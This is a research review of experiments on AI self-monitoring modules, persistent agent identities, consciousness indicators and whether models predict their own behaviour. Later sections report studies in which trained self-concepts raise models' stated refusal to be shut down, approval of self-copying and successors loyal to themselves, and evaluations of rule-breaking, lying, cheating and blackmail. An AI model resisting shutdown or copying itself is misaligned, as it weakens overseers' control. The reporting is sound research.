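In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) put an agent with about 37,400 parameters on a ring-shaped track with five pieces of food and two predators. The agent gains 1 point for eating and loses 5 for getting caught. Its core is three small networks that carry information from step to step, one changing quickly, one slowly and one in between.

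Three self-monitoring modules read the hidden states of these networks. The metacognition module outputs a confidence level and a measure of surprise, which is the gap between the hidden states it predicted and the ones that followed. The self-model predicts the agent's own hidden states five steps ahead. The third module outputs a "felt duration", which adjusts how much the agent values later rewards.

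In the add-on version, the agent receives the modules' outputs along with its observations. Training improves the modules' predictions, but the policy, which chooses the agent's moves, doesn't have to use them. Xie trained each version from 20 random starting points, or seeds, and scored it by food eaten per death. After 10,000 steps, the add-on agent scored 0.75 and an agent without the modules scored 0.74.

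The modules' outputs had become almost constant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the confidence output typically had a standard deviation of 0.0024 within a run, and never more than 0.0051. This is less surprising given that no part of the training error compared the confidence output with the agent's actual success. Felt duration could also have little effect, because under Xie's formula, doubling it from 1 to 2 would lower the discount factor (the weight on the next step's reward) only from 0.990 to 0.989.

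Xie also tested directly whether the policy used the confidence output. In this *policy-sensitivity test*, the experimenter pauses the agent, changes one module's output by 0.5, and recalculates the probability of each move. The difference between the original probabilities *p* and the new ones *q* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)]

The measure is zero if the change makes no difference. Changing the confidence signal by about 200 times its usual variation gave an average below 0.00001. With three equally likely moves, that corresponds to shifting about 0.2 percentage points of probability from one move to another. The test covers only the next move, so it would miss an influence that builds up over many steps or acts only during training.

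Xie's explanation is that the modules added no new information. They calculated their outputs from hidden states the agent already had, so the policy could do without them.

### Wiring the modules into decisions

Xie then built a version that had to use the modules' outputs. Low confidence increased the encouragement to explore during training, surprise triggered an exchange of information among the three networks, and the self-model's predictions were fed directly into the policy. The main test used a harder world in which predators alternated between aggressive and passive phases, 30 per cent of the food was poisonous but looked normal, and the observations were noisy. The table gives average scores after 50,000 steps.

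| Agent | Parameters | Food per death |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on modules | 37,400 | 0.90 |
| Modules wired into decisions | 38,400 | 1.08 |
| No modules | 26,700 | 1.03 |
| No modules, larger network | 38,649 | 1.18 |
| Add-on modules trained on random targets | similar | 0.98 |

The wired version beat the add-on version by 0.18, or 0.62 standard deviations, which is just short of the usual standard for significance (*p* = 0.06). Its lead over the agent with no modules was small and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.67).

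The larger network, which is the capacity-matched control, has the highest score, though its lead over the wired version is not significant (*p* = 0.40). Xie doesn't report a test of its lead over the add-on version, but the published means and standard deviations give a *p* of about 0.01. Because this is one of ten possible pairings in the table, it is only moderate evidence that the parameters were more useful in a bigger network than in add-on modules.

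When Xie wired in one connection at a time, the self-model's predictions gave 1.04, confidence 0.96 and surprise 0.94. The self-model therefore seems to account for most of the gain over the add-on version. But connecting its predictions also doubles the number of inputs to the policy, so the gain could again come from extra capacity. Xie suggests feeding the policy the same number of random inputs as a control, but has not run that test.

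Xie recommends putting self-monitoring on the path to a decision. That advice fits MIRROR, where the external router cut confident failures far more than showing models their own scores did. The predator-prey results support a weaker claim, that modules may do less harm on that path than as add-ons. This advantage did not appear after 10,000 steps in the harder world, where the wired version scored 0.84 and the add-on version 0.87. Xie also tried the add-on modules in a two-dimensional world, but none of the agents learned to survive well enough for a useful comparison.

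Other built-in self-models have done better. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which agents with a model of their own attention cooperated better. They also describe work in which such agents became easier for others to predict, which would help an agent in a team but not one escaping predators alone. In their short position paper, they don't discuss whether those studies used capacity-matched controls.

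### Removing a self-model after training

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) removed the self-model after training, which shows whether the finished agent has come to depend on it. To find out whether an agent needs a self-model in the first place, researchers can train one without it.

Phua's agent moves around a small grid, sees a faint cue of one of two kinds, and reports which kind it saw by going to one of two zones. On half the trials it also gives a confidence level. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins 1 point if the report is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The agent learned its moves by imitating a program that knew the answers, and was trained separately to predict whether its own report would be correct.

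Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros. Accuracy hardly changed, from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent, but in all 20 seeds the AUROC of the confidence levels fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Phua calls this a loss of calibration, though AUROC measures discrimination. Phua also compares the result to blindsight, a condition in which people can respond correctly to things they report not seeing.

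Most of this result follows from how the network is wired. The self-model is the only input to the part that outputs confidence, so when that input is replaced with zeros, the output is nearly the same every time, about 0.54. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.50. The part that chooses moves doesn't use the self-model, so the removal could not affect it. The experiment confirms that the connections work as intended, but it doesn't show that competence and self-knowledge would be separable in an agent without this wiring.

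It also shows that monitoring adds little on an easy task. Because 0.54 is above the threshold, an agent without its self-model would bet every time and earn about 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 points per bet. An agent that detected all its errors would earn 0.88.

Removing the self-model was more informative when Phua tested how the agents handle noise. The agents also have a workspace, a shared store with four slots. It represents *global workspace theory*, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a store that broadcasts it to the rest of the system. When Phua added noise to the workspace, the accuracy of an agent without a self-model fell to 75 per cent at a noise level of only 0.04, while an agent with one stayed above 80 per cent even at 0.5. The second agent was just as robust when Phua switched its self-model off and let the policy read the workspace directly. Its robustness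 must therefore come from something other than the self-model filtering out noise, perhaps from how training with a self-model shaped the rest of the network.

Phua also removed the workspace. Agents that had to remember two cues reported both correctly 99.5 per cent of the time with four workspace slots, 28.1 per cent with two and 0 per cent with none. Failure with no slots was inevitable because the cues could reach the policy only through the workspace.

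### Self-monitoring without human language

A language model's training text is full of people describing and correcting themselves, so a model that catches its own mistake may be copying a human habit. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, tested whether self-monitoring can form without such text. They also call it circular to build a self-monitoring module into an agent and then treat the agent's self-monitoring as a discovery.

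The agents are small networks that play a cooperative game in pairs. Each agent has one of three private states, which it sees only at the first step, and must act correctly on both its own state and its partner's. At each of ten steps it can send one of six symbols or stay silent, and there is a small penalty for sending a symbol. The symbols start with no meaning. Each agent also receives an echo of its last message, in which a random symbol replaces the original a quarter of the time.

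In all ten training runs, the agents learned to respond to a wrong echo. On average, they were 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak at the step after a wrong echo than after a correct one, while their partners' behaviour hardly changed. The size of the response varied a lot between runs, and only three produced frequent corrections.

To test whether the agents had merely learned to react to an extra input, Wu and Xiao trained others with a *yoked* echo, a symbol that the same agent had sent at the same step of a different game. These agents communicated almost as well but ignored the echo. Forcing an error into it had almost no effect on their speech, whereas the same intervention with a genuine echo raised the chance of speaking by 23 percentage points.

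In another version, both agents' symbols came back in random order, with no label showing who had sent which. An error in an agent's own symbol still raised its chance of speaking by 24 points, compared with 7 for an error in its partner's. The agents had therefore learned to tell their own messages from their partners', an ability that researchers also test in language models.

The corrections were useful to the partner, whose accuracy about the sender's state fell by 7.9 points when Wu and Xiao replaced a correction with a symbol from another game. If an agent's state changed after it had sent a message, it sent the symbol for the new state instead of repeating the old one.

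A simple form of self-monitoring can therefore develop without human language or a module designed for it, although the experimenters supplied the echo and a reward for getting the message across. Agents trained without an echo communicated almost as well, so self-monitoring contributed only slightly to success in this game. Wu and Xiao don't claim that the agents are conscious, and the result doesn't show where a language model's self-corrections come from.

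### From architecture to consciousness

Some researchers use an agent's architecture as evidence about whether it could have experiences. They start from theories of which functions go with consciousness in people, then look for the same functions in a machine. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 *indicator properties* from such theories. Their working hypothesis is *computational functionalism*, the disputed view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

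Several indicators resemble components developers add to agents. One, from higher-order theories, is monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise. These theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Another indicator is a model that predicts and helps control the system's own attention. A third, a model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs, is close to a world model. None of the 14 indicators requires memory that outlasts a session.

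Butlin and colleagues hold that an agent with more indicators is more likely to be conscious. How much more likely depends on how closely the agent's functions match those the theory describes, how strong the evidence for the theory is, and how probable computational functionalism is. Suppose someone gives computational functionalism a 50 per cent chance, global workspace theory a 20 per cent chance if functionalism is true, and a particular agent a 50 per cent chance of meeting the theory's conditions. Multiplying these gives a 5 per cent chance that the agent is conscious by this route.

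Butlin and colleagues found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of 2023. Their abstract originally reported no obvious barriers to building conscious AI, but they later changed this to no obvious technical barriers to building systems that satisfy the indicators, and added that such a system would not necessarily be conscious. A follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also uses indicators to adjust the probability that a particular system is conscious. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the follow-up argues that the method can also accommodate theories outside computational functionalism.

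Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, make a more specific argument about language-model agents. They take global workspace theory to require four things:

1. Several modules work in parallel.
2. The modules' outputs compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the current contents of the workspace influence which ones win.
3. The workspace keeps and manipulates this information, partly to make it coherent.
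4. The workspace sends the results back to enough of the modules.

The simulated townspeople of *Generative Agents* don't meet the conditions of global workspace theory, because everything they perceive, believe and plan enters one memory stream without competing for a place. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would keep the same language model but divide the stream into separate modules for perceptions, beliefs, and desires and plans. At intervals, a function would select 50 items for the workspace, for example the ten most striking perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest on importance, relevance and recency. They conclude that such an agent would be conscious if global workspace theory is right.

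Whether an agent meets the theory's conditions depends heavily on how leniently one reads the theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend their conditions partly with thought experiments. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious, so a small workspace cannot be essential. They use a similar argument to drop the requirement that the workspace broadcast to every module, and in their design it sends nothing back to the perception module. But Butlin and colleagues' list requires information in the workspace to be available to all modules, so the same agent could meet the first set of conditions and not the second.

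A component can also be named for a function it doesn't perform. Xie's agent had a metacognition module, but its confidence output was nearly constant and the policy ignored it. This is more of a problem for careless uses of Butlin and colleagues' list than for the list itself, because their indicators describe functions. One of them requires a strong disposition to update beliefs in line with the monitor's output. An assessor would have to alter that output and see whether anything changed, as in the policy-sensitivity test, instead of relying on the module's name.

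Even if a component works, developers may have included it only to match the list of indicators. Butlin and colleagues distrust behavioural tests because developers can train a system to imitate human behaviour, but developers could also imitate an architecture. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) calls a system with many indicators but a replaceable causal history a "perfect mirror". It argues that indicators leave open whether there is any subject to have the experiences, a separate matter that it calls causal liability.

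If the indicators are functions that are sufficient for consciousness, it makes no difference whether evolution or an engineer put them there. But if they only tend to accompany consciousness in humans and animals, a system designed around them provides much weaker evidence. Phua's agents have both a workspace and a self-model, yet Phua states that they are not conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini likewise consider very simple workspace systems more doubtful candidates for consciousness than language-model agents, because the simple systems have limited abilities.

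Normandale and colleagues propose finding a variable inside a large model that seems to represent the model's own attention, altering it, and checking whether the model's priorities and its reports about them both shift as predicted. If both did, the reports would depend on something in the model beyond habits of speech. Normandale and colleagues do not claim that a model of one's own attention is enough for experience.

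### Testing the three components together

None of these small agents can show how a monitor, a memory and a world model work together in a language-model agent, but a *factorial experiment* could. It would run eight versions of the agent on the same tasks, one for each combination of the three components switched on or off (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

Suppose *y*₁₁ is the success rate with both memory and a world model, *y*₁₀ the rate with memory alone, *y*₀₁ with a world model alone, and *y*₀₀ with neither. Their joint effect, or interaction, is:

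(*y*₁₁ − *y*₀₁) − (*y*₁₀ − *y*₀₀)

If the four rates are 65 per cent with both components, 50 with memory alone, 45 with the world model alone and 40 with neither, memory adds 20 points when there is a world model and 10 when there is not, so the interaction is 10 points. This could happen if stored records of past actions made the world model's predictions more accurate. The interaction could also be negative, for instance if both components prevented the same mistakes.

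Each component also needs a capacity-matched control. The control for the monitor could interrupt at random moments and ask the agent to check its work. For memories and predictions, the control could be neutral text of the same length. This text should not mislead the agent the way Chen and Chen's shuffled observations did, because a harmful control makes the real component look better than it is.

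The experiment would need more than 3,100 runs, about 390 of each version, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point interaction between two components, assuming independent runs and success rates near 50 per cent. Detecting a 10-point effect of one component would take a quarter as many. The experimenter could also adapt the policy-sensitivity test by changing only the monitor's stated chance of success, from 90 to 20 per cent, and comparing the agent's next actions.

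A search of recent preprints found no experiment that varies all three components in combination. Upreti and colleagues propose separate tests of an agent's memory, planning, tools, control flow and self-monitoring, but they leave the experiments to future work, and separate tests would not measure how the components interact. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tests part of such a design. Its agent has a store of memories and a second model that decides when to give a reminder, and one ablation removes the store but keeps the second model. The paper does not vary a world model.

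*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) comes closest. It tests WorldMind, a system that combines stored experience with a verifier, on simulated household tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo. The average score was 45.0 with neither part. Adding stored experience without the verifier lowered it to 36.0 with raw records of past successes and 33.9 with distilled lessons. The full system scored about 59. No version was tested with the verifier alone, so the results don't show how much of the full system's gain depends on stored experience.

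## Stored self-descriptions and continuity of identity

Xie and Phua built self-models into their agents' networks. A language-model agent usually gets its identity from text instead. Ada, the persistent agent in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with unmodified weights. Its profile, the Card, contains a fixed identity statement and eleven values, each with a description of how it can go wrong. The harness inserts the identity statement word for word at every model call and adds relevant memories from earlier sessions.

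First-person memories can supply an identity too. The entry "I declined to skip the tests on Monday" in the coding agent's memory records an event, but also suggests how the agent usually behaves. Some harnesses let the agent edit its own profile when it reflects on its memories.

A stored self-description might change what an agent does, or only what it says about itself. The effect on what it says depends on the question. In *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), agents had stored identifiers for their "direct parent", a fact about their origin. They gave these identifiers in all 48 answers to direct questions, but in only 1 of 48 open-ended self-portraits.

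### Profiles that agents rewrite

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they needed water to survive. Their characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The original profile was fixed, but the agent could edit a current copy. As in *Generative Agents*, an agent reflected when the combined importance ratings of its new memories reached a threshold. The model then received both profiles and some important memories, and decided whether to revise the current profile.

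Over nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The prompt never mentions self-deception, but it has the model compare an old description of itself with the current one and decide whether it has changed, which encourages such statements. Ng and colleagues have not yet run a version that hides the original profile or leaves out the characters. The statements may therefore come from the prompt or the model's training and have little to do with events in the desert.

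In a second experiment, the team set the reflection threshold at 40, 80 or 150 and ran each version for 40 steps. Five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. As expected, agents with more chances to revise did so more often. Eight revisions are too few to show much about their direction, and the record over-represents survivors because agents that die early never get to revise.

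Ng and colleagues measured edits to self-descriptions but did not test whether the agents' behavior changed as well. The simulation does not enforce an agent's boundaries, so an agent can add a rule and break it on the next move. In one run, an agent called Hale revised its profile five times and came to describe itself as capable of self-deception, but never completed a trade.

### Putting the old description back

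Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that restoring the old text of an agent's profile after a bad edit can fail to restore its earlier behaviour, because the agent may have stored memories while the edited profile was in force.

Tallam tested the idea on GPT-4.1 mini. The baseline description specified careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, while the edited version specified concise, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then advised on five risky decisions, such as whether to roll out a security patch based on incomplete data. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer for how strongly it showed the decisive style and how well it matched the description in the prompt at the time.

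| Condition | Description in the prompt | Memory | Decisive style | Fit with the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Baseline | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Gathered under the edit | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Baseline | Gathered under the edit | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit alone immediately changed the agent's advice. Restoring the baseline description undid only part of the change, leaving a residual drift of 5.4 − 2.0 = 3.4 points, or 68% of the original shift of 7.0 − 2.0 = 5.0 points.

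The experiment tested one small model on five tasks, with a model as judge, and the agent gave advice without acting on it. The experiment also lacked a control agent that had the baseline description throughout. Users kept rewarding speed and confidence while the agent was gathering memories, so a control agent with the same users might have stored the same preferences. The remaining decisiveness may therefore reflect what the users wanted, in which case the memory worked as intended.

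Tallam later ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 that used no judge and instead measured how far each answer's embedding was from that of the control answer. After the baseline description was restored, the answers were still about 80 per cent as far from the control as they had been under the edit with memory. But the "memory" was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance. The restored agent read the baseline description plus these notes, just as an agent whose description had never been edited would have. The distance must therefore come from the notes, not the edit. The models may have copied the notes' brevity, since GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 after the restoration. Tallam accepts that the pilot does not establish memory as the cause and plans a larger study that includes a condition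 in which the memory is cleared.

### When the profile survives only in the history

Where a profile appears in the prompt can matter as much as its wording. In February 2026, Paul, an always-on assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces the fault to the harness, which put Paul's profile in the system prompt only on the first turn of a session. On later turns, the model could still read the conversation in which it had acted as Paul, but the system prompt had shrunk from 44,654 characters to 27,478. It no longer contained the profile, the details of the chat channel or the instructions for "heartbeats", the scheduled messages that kept the agent checking for work.

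Fraile Navarro recreated the fault by sending the agent between 1 and 15 heartbeats, followed by a greeting from a person. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions when only the first system prompt contained the profile, and in none of 20 when every system prompt did. In the failures, it spoke of Paul in the third person, treated the greeting as part of someone else's conversation, or sent only a heartbeat acknowledgement. One heartbeat was enough to cause the failure in all ten sessions where only one was sent. Restoring the profile before the greeting prevented the failure in all ten sessions that kept the line identifying the channel, and in all ten that omitted it.

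The text in the system prompt clearly affected behaviour here, since whether a user got a proper reply depended on it. But when the agent had just had a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, none of 20 sessions failed, even without the profile in the system prompt. That conversation differed from a heartbeat in both form and content, so the experiment cannot show which of the two maintained the persona.

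A reversion could also go unnoticed. When the greeting did not use Paul's name, ten agents without the profile showed no sign of trouble in their replies, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked "who am I talking to right now?" Fraile Navarro put the same question to 18 agents that had gone back to chatting normally after a user corrected them. Only one put Paul first, compared with all 17 agents that had the profile. This scoring came after coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names, but the original scoring gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

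"I'm Claude" is a true statement about the underlying model, and by then nothing in the system prompt contradicted it. The agents may simply have answered from the highest-priority text. The study covers one model and one harness.

### The same identity on different models

Engineers who upgrade an agent's model usually load the old profile and memories into the new model and expect the agent to stay the same. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation with three models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. The stored identity consisted of a profile stating that rules are non-negotiable and three first-person memories of resisting pressure to cut corners.

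Each run had three turns. The model first described how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose among several options in a workplace scenario, and finally received a message challenging its choice. A judge model rated the opening commitment from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final choice complied with policy. The 5,760 runs used 96 items, all variations on 12 scenarios.

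Every model promised to comply in every run, with a rating of 4 or 5. The table shows what they then chose.

| Model | Complied with the stored identity (per cent) | Change due to the stored identity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1 | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5 | +1.2 |

Replacing Gemma with GLM would lower compliance by 3.3 points without changing what the model promises. GLM and DeepSeek differ by only 0.7 points, which may be no more than the variation between repeated runs of one model. Kang and colleagues define the "say-do gap" as the share of runs in which a model promised to follow the rules and then broke them. The gap ranges from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent. Since every model always promised, the gap is the same as its failure rate, which is fairly low.

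Gemma broke the rules in about 9 per cent of runs without the stored identity and about 3 per cent with it, although its promises were equally firm in both conditions. A stored self-description can therefore change behaviour in ways that asking about commitment does not detect. The same text had no detectable effect on the other two models' choices or promises. Adding an instruction to keep the documented identity after the "update" made no significant difference to any model.

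These results need some caution because the choices were multiple-choice answers, the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and no version of the prompt contained neutral text of the same length.

### Training a model to say what "I" means

Developers can also train a self-description into a model's weights, where an engineer cannot simply delete it as they could a file. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on different definitions of "I". In one version, "I" refers to the model's weights, and the model ends when no copy of them exists. In the others, "I" refers to a single running instance, a whole family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues, and a separate model checked that these expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

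The researchers then gave the models hypothetical choices. In one, a maintainer proposed ending something, such as the running process or the current goal. In others, the model had to say whether an identical deployment elsewhere was itself, whether that deployment could replace it, and whether to approve a copy of itself that had no practical benefit. The model also chose how to set up a more capable successor. The table shows averages across the five models. The first column is the change from the untrained models in percentage points, and the rest are percentages of responses.

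| What "I" means | Refuses to end it (change) | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Accepts replacement by it | Approves copying itself | Makes the successor its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | under 1 | 47 | 15 | 4 |
| Weights | +45 | 70 | 74 | 53 | 11 |
| Family | +27 | 39 | 74 | 42 | 48 |
| Goal | +8 | 80 | 95 | 43 | 44 |
| Preferences | +24 | 83 | 84 | 45 | 43 |
| Single instance | +52 | 0 | 11 | 24 | 10 |

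Each version became more protective of whatever it identified with. In 14 of 20 cases the models also became more willing to let other things end, so they had not become more stubborn in general. A model that identified with its weights usually accepted deletion if an identical deployment remained (74 per cent), but rarely if an unrelated system took over (18 per cent). The version that identified with a single instance rejected both, which makes sense if that instance ends either way.

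Hao and Ho consider the approval of self-copying their most important result for AI safety. But much of the rise in approval was not specific to copying oneself. Approval for copying an unrelated system also rose, from zero to between 16 and 29 per cent in the four versions that can exist in several places at once. The preference for copying oneself over another system grew by only 5 to 12 points.

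The choices about successors changed more. In 96 per cent of responses, untrained models set up the successor to follow the operator. The family, goal and preference versions did so in 41 to 46 per cent of responses, and in the rest they mostly made the successor a continuation of themselves.

The training dialogues contained no wish to survive, but they described when the models would "end". The models had presumably learned from human writing that ending is something to avoid, so the training only had to specify what would count as their own end. These results show only what the models said they would choose, since none of them had tools or took a real action. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

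### Parts of an identity that are never active together

A profile can guide a decision only if the model can read it when it decides. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) measures this by dividing an identity into ingredients, such as a name, a role and a constraint. An ingredient is *active* at a step if it is present in a form that can affect the next model call. Over several steps, the identity *occurs* if each ingredient is active at some step. It is *co-instantiated* if all of them are active at the same step at least once.

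Suppose the coding agent's harness retrieves one line of the profile at each step and removes it afterwards.

| Step | Event | Name | Role: repair the order service | Constraint: never block orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer asks who the agent is | Active | – | – |
| 2 | The engineer asks about its rules | – | – | Active |
| 3 | The agent runs the index command | – | Active | – |

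All three ingredients occur, but they are never active together. The agent can correctly answer questions about its name and rules, but its constraint is not in view at step 3, when it runs a command that blocks orders.

*Weak persistence* is the share of such stretches in which the whole identity occurs, and *strong persistence* is the share in which it is co-instantiated. The stretch above counts as 1 for weak persistence and 0 for strong persistence. If all the ingredients occurred in nine stretches out of ten but were active together in only four, weak persistence would be 0.9 and strong persistence 0.4. Strong persistence can never exceed weak persistence, because ingredients that are active together have each occurred.

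A perfect strong score doesn't guarantee that the profile is loaded when the agent acts. If the harness loaded the entire profile at step 2 and removed it before step 3, the stretch would count as co-instantiated, but the agent would run the command without its constraint. The engineer should therefore look only at the step where the agent acts. For a stretch of one step, the two scores are the same.

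An active ingredient may also have no influence on what the agent does. GLM made much the same choices with the full stored identity in its prompt as without it. Paul's name was still in the conversation when the agent stopped speaking as Paul, so a score based only on whether the name appeared anywhere in the context would have missed the failure. Perrier and Bennett present the measure without results from real agents. They also relate it to consciousness through two rival postulates, but don't choose between them. The first requires all the ingredients of a conscious moment to be present at a single step, and the second allows them to be spread over several.

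### What is the agent that persists?

If the company moved the coding agent to a new server and replaced its model but kept its files, Zhao and Zhao (2026) would call it the same agent. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, they define the persisting agent as an identity record, a memory and a versioned body of code, which includes its prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness and server are replaceable. They moved one working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed its model and harness, and checked that its identity record, memory, code version and 22 past task numbers were preserved.

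Files are easy to copy, so a matching record alone cannot establish continuity of identity. If someone puts the coding agent's files on two servers, both copies have the same name and the same memories of Monday. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a rule of authority. The old copy must stop before the new one starts, and only the authorised successor may continue the work. They do not claim that the successor will behave like its predecessor, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that it may not.

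If an agent is the same thing as its model, that would explain why GLM and DeepSeek acted much the same with or without their stored identity, and why Paul reverted to being Claude. But one model can run thousands of agents at once, so on this view Paul and a coding agent with the same weights would be one agent, even though they have different memories, users and jobs.

A third answer is that the agent is the running combination of its parts. Kang and colleagues define an agent as a model, a stored state and a way of interacting. Replacing the model therefore produces a new configuration, and only a test can show whether it still behaves like the old one. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also identifies the agent with something that is running. On his account, a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the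 abstract model or a piece of hardware.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, identify a self by the memories, beliefs and goals that a system now treats as its own, and by how it uses them, without requiring a shared history. Two copies of the coding agent would realise the same self, whichever one the company had authorised, and an agent's invented past would be part of its self. Changing the model leaves most of these contents in place but can alter how the agent uses them, which fairly describes the difference between Gemma and GLM. Yoshizawa and Kanai also argue that systems with a sufficiently developed self of this kind are candidates for moral concern, even while nobody knows whether they have experiences.

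Others doubt that such an entity exists. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Birch that several language models may help produce one character in a single conversation. If so, Birch argues, no continuous mind underlies the character, and users only project one onto it.

The company can manage its agent without settling this dispute, but it has to check the agent's permissions and behavior separately. Zhao and Zhao's record can show which copy may use the production database. After every change of model, profile or harness, the engineer has to test again whether that copy still asks before it blocks orders, because the record cannot show this.

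## Whether models can predict their own behaviour

Testing an agent again after every change takes time, so an engineer might instead ask it whether it would still get permission before blocking orders. The answer is useful only if it reflects this agent and not coding agents in general. To check this, an experimenter can measure how often an agent does something, ask it to predict that rate, and compare its prediction with predictions made without self-knowledge.

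An agent's predictions about itself need to be compared with those of someone who knows only how coding agents usually behave. Suppose the agent predicts that it will ask permission in 90 per cent of trials, and it does so in 90 out of 100. If nearly all coding agents ask about that often, that person could have given the same figure, so the agent's accuracy would not show that it knows itself well.

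### Llama and GPT-4o predict each other

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model can. They fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option in response to a given prompt. They then trained a different model to predict the same properties from records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Since each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, the result can't be due to one of them being better at prediction in general.

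After a model had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour with further training. The model's predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, so it had not just memorised facts about the old one. But the models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), and they failed to predict properties of long answers.

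These results suggest privileged access, though other explanations are possible. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that if two models have different training data or learning biases, each may predict its own behaviour better than the other can without introspecting. For instance, each might find habits like its own easier to learn. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but argues that the experiments don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. A model may simply start working out its answer to the prompt and then report a property of that answer.

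That method works only for a single prompt in the model's context. The engineer is asking about a tendency, meaning how often the agent would do something across many situations.

### Predicting tendencies

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their own tendencies. Its nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, cheating for points, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, and drastic acts such as blackmail. The last two used a simulated airline desk and measured how often the agent broke company policy and how often it passed the customer to a person. The paper tested nine models, three of which (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) ran both with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

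Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user disagrees. For example, a model might give in on 10 per cent of its correct history answers and 40 per cent of its correct law answers. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across conditions. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in step with the behaviour, and a correlation of 0 means that they don't track it. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores 0, as Llama-3.3-70B did for sycophancy when it predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject.

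The table shows average correlations for models' predictions about themselves, their answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and a third prediction that does not come from the model being tested.

| Information given | About itself | About AI agents in general | Outside prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
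| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (an outside analyst with the same rates) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' predictions about themselves) |

When the models had only a description, their reports about themselves barely predicted their behaviour. The correlation was higher, at 0.22, when they had to choose which of two situations would make them more likely to act, perhaps because this didn't require them to admit to any particular rate. Seeing the exact items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about AI agents in general predicted the models' behaviour at least as well. The 95 per cent confidence interval puts the advantage of asking a model about itself at no more than 0.03.

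The 0.35 in the last row comes from averaging several models' answers, which evens out individual errors and gives it an advantage over a single model's answer. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's item-by-item predictions against its own behaviour and against that of each other model. The correlations were 0.27 for a model's own behaviour and 0.25 for other models' behaviour.

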